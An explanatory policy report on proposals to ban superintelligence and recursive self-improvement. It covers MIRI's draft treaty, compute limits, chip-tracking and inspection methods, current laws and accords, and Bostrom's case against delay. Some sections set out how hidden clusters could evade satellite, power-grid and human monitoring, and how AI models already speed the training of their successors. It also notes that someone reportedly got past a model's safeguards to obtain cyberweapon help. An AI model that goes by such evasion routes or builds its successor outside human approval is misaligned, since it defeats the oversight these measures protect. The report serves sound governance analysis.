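A ban would target recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop that Anthropic defines as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". If a law included the word "fully", a company could evade it by having one engineer approve the design. Without that word, the law would cover much of AI companies' daily work, as well as a hospital using a coding assistant to retrain its scan-reading software. Legislators could instead require a named person to set the aim of each large training run and approve its start.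 That would be easy to check, but someone who couldn't follow the AI's reasoning might approve whatever it proposed.

A limit on training compute is much easier to define because it is a number. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and an inspector can check the estimate against the number of chips and the hours they ran. The limit would not cover improvements that come from better methods or from giving an existing model more time to think. It would also restrict large models built for harmless purposes, such as driving cars, unless the law exempted them. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, and they use compute only because it can be measured in advance.

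Restricting research would cover the better methods, but it is the hardest of these bans to define. A technique that makes a frontier model cheaper to train might also improve the speech recognition in a hearing aid, and McGinnis's point that nobody can predict which discoveries will advance AI applies to regulators as well as scientists. The ban would probably miss a few people working quietly on ordinary computers, and it would forbid much harmless work, including efforts to make chips use less electricity.

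### One treaty, clause by clause

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a treaty that would ban superintelligence and limit compute and research. They present its numbers as best guesses. In November 2025, they believed the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but they accepted that governments were not willing to.

Article I forbids members to build superintelligence or let anyone in their territory build it. Members must also help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against such work in countries outside the treaty. Article II treats any unauthorised AI development above the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if the developer denies that aim. Article III puts an Executive Council in charge. Its only founding members are the United States and China, and each has a veto. A technical body can change the limits immediately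 in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

Article IV sets the limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Forbidden |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Less than 10²² FLOP | Free |

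In the band that needs approval, developers must hand over their code and data in advance and use only methods from an approved list. The top limit is deliberately below the amount of computation companies were already using to train models. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues compare this limit with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which navies scrapped ships they already had. Older AI models would stay in use, partly because developers have published many of them and can't recall the copies.

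Article V turns to the chips and measures them against the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Every cluster with the power of more than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. The article gives members 120 days to find and declare their clusters, but the timetable in the appendix allows two years for the smallest. That timetable roughly follows how long each size of cluster would take to reach the limits with its chips running at half their top speed:

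| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | None |

For most cluster sizes, the deadline falls at about the time a cluster that started work on the first day would cross the 10²⁴ limit. A cluster of 100,000 chips would cross it on the first morning, so governments would need to know where the largest clusters were before the treaty began.

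Article VI requires inspectors to track new chips from the factory to installation in a declared facility. Factories that nobody can monitor must stop making AI chips, and members may not export chips to non-members unless the technical body makes an exception. Under Article VII, inspectors use cameras, power measurements and other checks to work out what the declared chips are doing. If they can't tell, the operator must switch the chips off.

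Articles VIII and IX restrict research that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute it needs. They also cover research on better AI chips and on training a model across many sites. Members may not fund, teach or publish research in the prohibited category, but work on a single application, such as diagnosing disease, stays legal. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this plausible. But they concede that an unconventional approach might need only a few researchers and common hardware, and millions of people have some technical knowledge of AI.

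Article X protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. It also allows "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, up to 20 a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. The council has to approve each one unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory.

If a dispute over a suspected breach can't be settled under Article XI, Article XII allows members to act. They should normally try sanctions first, but any member with credible evidence may go on to sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes these actions as "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations". The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and other members agree not to retaliate.

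An attack on a small country would resemble the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. But both founding members are nuclear powers, and either might retaliate if attacked, despite having promised not to. The treaty would therefore restrain other countries much better than it would restrain the two that run it.

The last three articles set out how permitted models are tested, how the treaty can be amended and how countries can withdraw. Before leaving, a country must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. A government leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to comply, but its refusal would at least warn the others.

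### How a fixed limit decays

The compute limit restricts how much computation a developer can use, but better methods produce more capable models with the same amount. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) assumes that efficiency would still improve by 50 per cent a year under their treaty. The table shows how long 16 H100s would take to train a model as capable as one that could have been trained with 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty began.

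| Years since the treaty began | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises 50 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 244 days | 487 days |
| 2 | 81 days | 325 days |
| 3 | 27 days | 217 days |
| 5 | 3 days | 96 days |

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a training run that takes 1.2 days on 10,000 chips would take about an hour on the same chips after three years. After a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP, which nobody has to report, would produce what originally took 10²⁴. If efficiency grew by 50 per cent a year instead, that would take about eleven years.

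The technical body could lower its limits to keep up, but it would then have to register smaller and smaller clusters. If efficiency tripled every year, the threshold would fall from 16 chips to five after one year and to less than one after three. Writing about autonomous weapons, Castel and Castel similarly doubted that inspectors could catch an engineer working secretly on a personal computer. Scher and colleagues aren't sure that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

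The treaty restricts research to prevent this, and it also has to guard against sudden advances. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the compute needed about sevenfold, or nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

The decay may be slower for a small secret cluster than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gains they could account for depended on scale, so a cluster of 16 chips might benefit little from them. But the treaty's limits are already becoming less restrictive. If efficiency has tripled since August 2025, a training run at the legal maximum would now match DeepSeek-V3, which the limit was originally low enough to exclude.

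### A simpler proposal and a higher limit

Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, makes a simpler proposal in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay published in Persuasion in June. The United States would prohibit superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international ban on the principle of "trust but verify". Countries that joined would police their own territory and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against those that did not.

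The essay gives no compute limit and proposes no restrictions on research. Its proposal is therefore easier to support than MIRI's treaty and would leave most AI work alone, but it postpones deciding which act is illegal. Miotti warns that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor. That is a good reason to act soon, but nothing in the essay would slow the fall in the resources required.

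A plan that Miotti and colleagues published in 2025 would forbid training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and require licences for those above 10²⁵, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026). Their paper, *How to Catch a GPU*, compares eight sets of proposals. Four give compute limits, and the highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times MIRI's.

A high limit is easier to enforce. At the speeds in MIRI's table, 10,000 hidden chips would exceed MIRI's limit in 1.2 days but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. However, a high limit also allows larger training runs. According to Anthropic's chief architect, most of this year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. Miotti's earlier plan would have allowed them, although some might have needed licences, and Claude models already write most of Anthropic's code.

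### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping declared chips from doing forbidden work, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. Tracking new chips is relatively easy because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Three companies make the high-speed memory. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of factories. China is developing its own supply chain, which would also need inspecting.

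Chips already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located only 15 per cent of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more tracing would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Smuggling adds to the difficulty, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

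Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on such a small building. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

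Koopmanschap and Barten think electricity records would also fail to reveal small sites, because a site with 100 chips uses no more power than many ordinary businesses. Parshall is more hopeful, because training draws power steadily day and night, while most businesses use far less at night. Of 796 larger buildings in one set of measurements, only six had demand as steady as an AI cluster's. He estimates that even a 16-chip site uses about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as twenty American homes.

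Such searches have a precedent in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing power at perhaps 4,000 sites in the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that each site used about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The electricity company compared the power entering each part of its network with the power reaching customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

A cluster hidden inside a larger business would be much harder to spot. Parshall assumes that the business would need to use at least five times as much power as the cluster. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site in a secret network, inspectors would often have to visit about 30,000 places a year, roughly as many as America's workplace-safety inspectors visit now. They would need the cooperation of the country's government, so inspections are better suited to catching a company than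 a state.

A state could power a cluster without using the grid. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers, and that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. After five years at that rate, a cluster with the same computing power would need only about 12 megawatts, which is why the treaty also restricts research on more efficient chips.

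Whistleblowers and spies can sometimes find what satellites and meters can't, because even a secret data centre needs builders, technicians and researchers. Scher and Thiergart think investigators could be using human sources in less than a year. Human sources are most useful against large projects, since a small site has fewer people who might talk.

### How large could a hidden project be?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders would find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. They can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000. The million or so untraced chips give a rough upper bound on the size of a single hidden cluster. These estimates are uncertain because the 10,000 threshold comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites.

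At the speeds in MIRI's table, 10,000 hidden chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months, and 100,000 could do it in 12 days. Most of this year's Claude models took less compute than that to train. A shortage of chips therefore wouldn't stop a secret project of this size, but it would also need compute for experiments and people who knew the latest methods, so it couldn't simply reproduce a frontier developer's work.

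Parshall's figures suggest that larger training runs would be easier to detect. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP within two years would take about 20,000 H100 chips and 32 megawatts of power. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to conceal that much, and all of them are in well-documented industries such as oil refining and steel, so inspectors could visit every one.

The builders could instead spread the work across many small sites. A hundred clusters of 16 chips would cost about $50 million and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week, ignoring the time lost in coordinating them. This would be illegal because the treaty treats linked chips as one cluster, but someone would have to discover the link. Using more sites also gives inspectors more chances. If they had a 3 per cent chance of finding each site, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of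 the hundred, though they would still have to find it before the week was over.

In its June essay, Anthropic warned that "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". It added that the same chips have many uses, and that anyone who secretly carried on while others stopped could take the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* presents this as a reason to think the history of arms control is an inadequate model for AI.

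Anthropic is right about the training run itself. Operators can switch a data centre from legal to illegal work without any change visible from outside, and the finished model is a file that they can copy. The comparison is less convincing for the building, because a 32-megawatt data centre is hard to hide. Inspectors therefore have to find the chips before the forbidden run starts, because looking for the run would usually be too late.

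### What inspectors could use now

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | In use | Unreliable below about 10,000 chips |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | In use at nuclear sites | Someone has to find the site first |
| Whistleblowers and spies | Less than a year | Small projects employ few people |
| Tracking new chips | Could start now | Misses chips already sold |
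| Power-grid monitoring | In use against electricity theft | Hosts with large power needs, and private generators |
| Slow cables between chips | Works with 2025 methods | New training methods might need less data transfer |
| Secure monitoring devices on chips | Two to five years | Current chips are open to tampering |
| Checking what existing AI models are doing | Unsolved | Research can look like ordinary use |

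The slow cables work because training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. Devices built into the chips could eventually let inspectors monitor the chips remotely or switch them off. In 2024, a version that could resist a government's covert tampering was estimated to be two to five years away, and Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by late 2025. Until such devices exist, they would rely on people inside the data centres.

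The gap in the last row has become more serious since they wrote the treaty. In August 2025, they thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on preventing new training. But by June 2026, Anthropic reported that its models were already speeding up the development of new ones. The treaty would let declared data centres keep running today's models, so inspectors would have to determine whether thousands of copies were answering customers' questions or looking for a way to train a better model with less than 10²² FLOP.

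## Do any existing laws or agreements stop it?

No law or treaty in force in December 2026 forbids building superintelligence or letting AI systems design their own successors. Governments have rules for the largest AI models, and in June the United States forced a company to withdraw two of them. But most of the rules apply when a company releases a model, and an intelligence explosion would probably begin with models that only the company's staff can use.

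| Instrument | Does it bind? | Whom does it cover? | Does it touch self-improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with fines since August 2026 | Companies that sell the largest models in the EU | As a risk to assess, though lawyers disagree about purely internal models |
| California and New York frontier laws | Yes, New York's from January 2027 | Large developers | California's covers risks from internal use |
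| US export controls | Yes | Companies that officials choose to write to | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Not on paper | Developers of the leading models | Unknown, because the framework is secret |
| White House Accord | No | Six companies | Not in its published deadlines |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | No | 20 countries and the European Commission | Only through unspecified "capability thresholds" |
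| Paris Call | No | Six countries and ten companies | No common limits |

### Europe and the unreleased model

The EU's AI Act bans some kinds of AI, but self-improving AI is not one of them. Legislators added to the bans this year, and the National Law Review reports that the additions target systems designed to make realistic intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material.

The Act instead imposes duties on developers of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training. Developers must tell the European Commission when they know they are building such a model, and must assess and reduce its "systemic risks". The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers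 related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand access to a model, require safety measures, or have the model withdrawn from the market, but it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues".

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion. This might not deter a company that expects to win a race to superintelligence, and losing the European market would do it more harm than the fine. Enforcement also requires staff, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staffing inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 supervisors for these models by 2030, which is later than several forecasts for AGI.

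Most of the relevant companies have signed a voluntary code that sets out how to comply. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) lists four risks that signatories must always consider, including loss of control. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk. Signatories therefore have to consider whether their models could help start a feedback loop, but they largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

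AI Frontiers also identified what it called a crucial gap, because the Act regulates models placed on the EU market and misses those that a company uses only for its own research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, treats the question as open. The Act exempts models made solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model goes on sale. One of its recitals, the explanatory notes that courts use to interpret it, excludes purely internal processes unless they are essential to a product or affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that a model that writes most of the code for the next commercial model is essential to a product. The company could answer that this is the kind of research the Act exempts. Until a court or the Commission settles the matter, developers and the people relying on the law for protection can't be sure that it covers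 the most advanced work.

A company can build a model long before selling it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. That delay mattered less in 2023, when models contributed little to AI research.

### The states go further than Washington

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the "internal use" of their frontier models, and to send the state summaries of those assessments, normally every three months. They must also publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. But the law does not forbid using an AI system to build its successor, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If an intelligence explosion took only a few months, one or two summaries might cover all of it.

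California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. By Anthropic's account, most of this year's Claude models took less than that. They may still be covered, because California adds any later training to the total, but only by a small margin. Europe's lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, could cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* warned in a statement published with it that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years, most of them far from the frontier.

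New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed its own law. The legislators behind all three evidently don't think the laws are enough. In September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* that AI would probably advance faster than government could act. They asked AI companies to agree on a way to pace themselves that outsiders could verify.

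Any ban would also need China's participation, and China's rules have a similar gap. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public, and expressly exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China.

### Licensing without a licensing law

The federal government has acted more forcefully than any of these laws provide for, using powers Congress wrote for other purposes. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

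Officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that other companies' models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. The department relaxed the controls at the end of June. On 1 July, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had restored access.

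Rozenshtein thinks the order probably relied on export regulations that let officials require a single company to get a licence by sending it a letter, without public consultation. Officials had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but never to control access to an AI model. The legal basis was plausible but uncertain, because a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the model, and the United States has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export.

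The episode is evidence that governments have some power over AI companies. Anthropic, a leading developer, gave up its best products within hours of receiving a letter. But the order would have done little to stop an intelligence explosion, because Anthropic's American staff could legally have kept using both models to build the next ones. Losing its foreign researchers would have slowed the company, but only as a side effect of the order.

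Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* cites a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing". But in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

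In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner accepts that no single government step amounts to licensing, but argues that a company that has just seen a rival lose its main product won't treat the next request as optional. After Anthropic lost its models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. In early August officials reportedly finished the framework for these reviews, but they did not publish it.

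AI model releases now work much like licensing, but without the published standards and right of appeal that come with an ordinary licence. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the administration's case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy". Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* asks, among other things, how a developer can tell whether the White House framework covers its model. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish the framework, partly so that Congress could use it in drafting a law.

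Because of the secrecy, outsiders also can't tell whether the framework addresses self-improvement. When the order came out, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy urged officials to consider how much a model could speed up research and development, and to include models that companies never intend to release. If officials ignored this advice, a developer could avoid review of an alarming model by keeping it in-house, where it could still work on its successor.

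### Six companies and their auditors

On 29 September Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a White House accord on "Super Intelligence". The administration now uses that term for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the title overstates what the accord contains. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president presented them as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them.

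The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some after a meeting with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
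| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. The standards are also each company's own, so if they let AI systems run research with little supervision, an auditor could find the company fully compliant while a feedback loop was under way. Still, an outside auditor might learn how much of the research AI is doing, which the public can't currently check. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

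### Declarations without Washington or Beijing

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a binding international treaty, opened for signature in 2024. It commits members to keep their use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it doesn't limit how capable AI may become.

The most relevant diplomatic text of 2026 is the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, issued in September as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Twenty-two leaders and ministers from twenty countries and the European Commission signed it. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

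The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the leaders had urged binding safety measures, but their statement is not itself binding. A body that could carry out verification and call governments together would be a step towards the institutions a ban needs. However, governments have discussed autonomous weapons for twelve years without agreeing on a treaty, so a meeting called after AI had crossed a dangerous threshold would probably come too late. The thresholds would have to be low enough to give governments time to debate.

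Neither the United States nor China signed at the launch, but the signatories do have some leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes machines for manufacturing chips, and the European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market. The signatories have not promised to use that leverage to limit AI development.

A day after the launch, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). The same day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing".

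In November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the agreement sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

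The leaders of the United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, met in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said afterward that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, in the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Taken literally, that would rule out an AI system that designs and builds its successors on its own. But neither government has defined control, and a company could claim to have kept control as long as an employee approved each new model.

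On 23 November, Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Even if governments met that deadline in late 2027, they would still have to put the framework into national law.

### Who is asking for a ban?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. A conditional ban is easier to support than a permanent one, but the statement leaves open who would judge the consensus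 and which step towards superintelligence would be illegal.

An earlier petition, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used to do. It has more than 300 prominent supporters, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer. With less than a month left, governments have not agreed. The organisers had suggested that a group of willing states might at least launch negotiations on a binding treaty by the deadline, but the September call by twenty countries did not launch any.

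The campaign doesn't endorse any particular red line, but one of its examples would prohibit AI systems capable of "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". A company that wants recursive self-improvement will authorise it, so the rule would stop a runaway program but not a deliberate project.

Brakel (2026) reports in *We must pressure AI companies* that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have worked out how to make it safe. His demand targets the feedback loop itself, while most of the laws and pledges concern release, testing or paperwork. But Türk can't order governments or companies to do anything, and "limit" could mean anything from a small reduction to a near-total stop. Brakel's employer, the Future of Life Institute, goes further and wants every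 country to enforce a halt.

### What the public says

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept strict limits, although the wording of the questions matters. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64 per cent thought either that developers should never build superhuman AI or that they should not build it until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. Waiting for proof is hard to object to when the question doesn't mention any drawbacks.

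In a 2025 survey, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent preferred to keep the rules and 9 per cent preferred speed. But these rules could mean privacy law, so the result shows support for regulation in general, not for a ban on superintelligence.

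Neither question covered what the United States should do if China carried on. Vinge's argument depends on that case, and support might well be lower in it. People may also hold these opinions without voting on them. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI did not seem to decide November's elections outside some local races and ballot measures.

### What the new Congress could change

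Those elections gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Their quickest option is to investigate, because a committee can issue subpoenas without the president's consent. It could demand the secret framework and ask whether officials review models that companies don't release.

Passing a law is harder. Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Bills that the current Congress has not passed by January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. One of them, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review. That would replace an improvised power with a lawful one, but it would help against an intelligence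 explosion only if it also covered models that companies use internally.

A new federal law could also weaken existing protections. If Congress overrode the state laws and regulated only the release of models, it would remove California's requirement that developers manage the risks of using models internally.

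## Is slowing AI down better than banning superintelligence?

Even a successful ban on superintelligence could be a mistake, because it would block the technology's possible benefits as well as its harms. It would also require inspections, backed by force. Supporters of slower development hope to keep people in control while losing fewer of the benefits and relying less on enforcement.

### Lives lost while waiting

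In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues against a long delay because about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from disease and ageing, which a safe superintelligence might cure. He compares building one to risky surgery for a patient whose heart disease will otherwise be fatal, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do.

He starts with a simple choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that the machine kills everyone at once. Launching it lengthens the average life if

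(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever *x* is below 97 per cent. The figure of 1,400 years does most of the work here. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent.

In practice people could also wait while safety research reduces the risk. But some people would die during the wait. To match the 40 remaining years, Bostrom's model gives everyone a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. That is about three times the real death rate today, because the model spreads deaths evenly over time instead of concentrating them in old age, so it overstates the cost of a short wait. His formula balances the deaths against the falling risk and gives these best delays:

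| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is often pointless when safety research is very slow, and it soon becomes unnecessary if research is very fast. The formula also implies that people should launch as soon as the risk of extinction falls to a certain level, wherever it started. If research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, that level is 19 per cent, so in the third row humanity waits nine years and then launches at that risk.

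Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd has to reject one of its assumptions, most obviously that only people alive today count. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Bostrom notes that his earlier work showed very long delays could be worthwhile if those generations count too. In a forum discussion of the paper, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom declined to endorse the narrower view overall.

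The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient risks only their own life and can refuse the operation, whereas a company launching a superintelligence would risk everyone's life, including those of people who had said no. People's interests also differ. Bostrom finds that the old, sick and poor generally gain most from an early launch, while the young and healthy lose less by waiting. Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician who fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65, calls the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

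Prohibitionists can also reply that better medicine doesn't require superintelligence. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would still allow AI that diagnoses disease. Bostrom accepts that if people became confident of a 90 per cent drop in age-related decline within five years, waiting fifty years for superintelligence might make sense. He doesn't estimate how likely that is, but he doubts that weaker AI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach patients. A superintelligence's treatments would face at least some of the same delay, but in his model death rates fall as soon as the superintelligence is launched.

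Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Bostrom mainly about the risk of disaster, which they regard as almost certain. If the risk is above 97 per cent, even Bostrom's simplest calculation supports their position. They also seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, so the lives at stake in their proposal are those lost during the wait.

### Inspectors, vetoes and a sudden leap

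The second drawback of a ban is surveillance. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes a pause, argues that an effective pause would involve "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide. The proposed treaties are milder than this, since they concentrate on data centres and chip factories. But better methods would let smaller and smaller clusters do forbidden work, and inspectors would have to monitor those too.

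In 2019, Bostrom argued that if almost anyone could misuse a technology to destroy civilisation, societies would need policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt. He imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI analysed the footage and alerted officers to anything suspicious. He calculated that the system would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He thought such surveillance could protect civilisation but could also help a despot prevent rebellion.

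Governments can monitor 10,000 chips without making everyone wear a surveillance device like the "freedom tag". But if a ban lasts until a home computer is powerful enough to build superintelligence, they would have to monitor homes or abandon the ban. Supporters of a ban answer that restricting research postpones that moment. Those restrictions intrude more on ordinary life than a rule about large data centres, because they govern what people may publish and teach.

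A ban would also concentrate power. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, the United States and China could each veto changes, and other countries would depend on their restraint. If a government exempted its armed forces from a national ban, AI work might move into secret military projects, and Bostrom fears this would raise the risk of an AI-assisted coup. A worldwide ban without exemptions would avoid that problem but leave nowhere for the work to continue if the ban proved mistaken.

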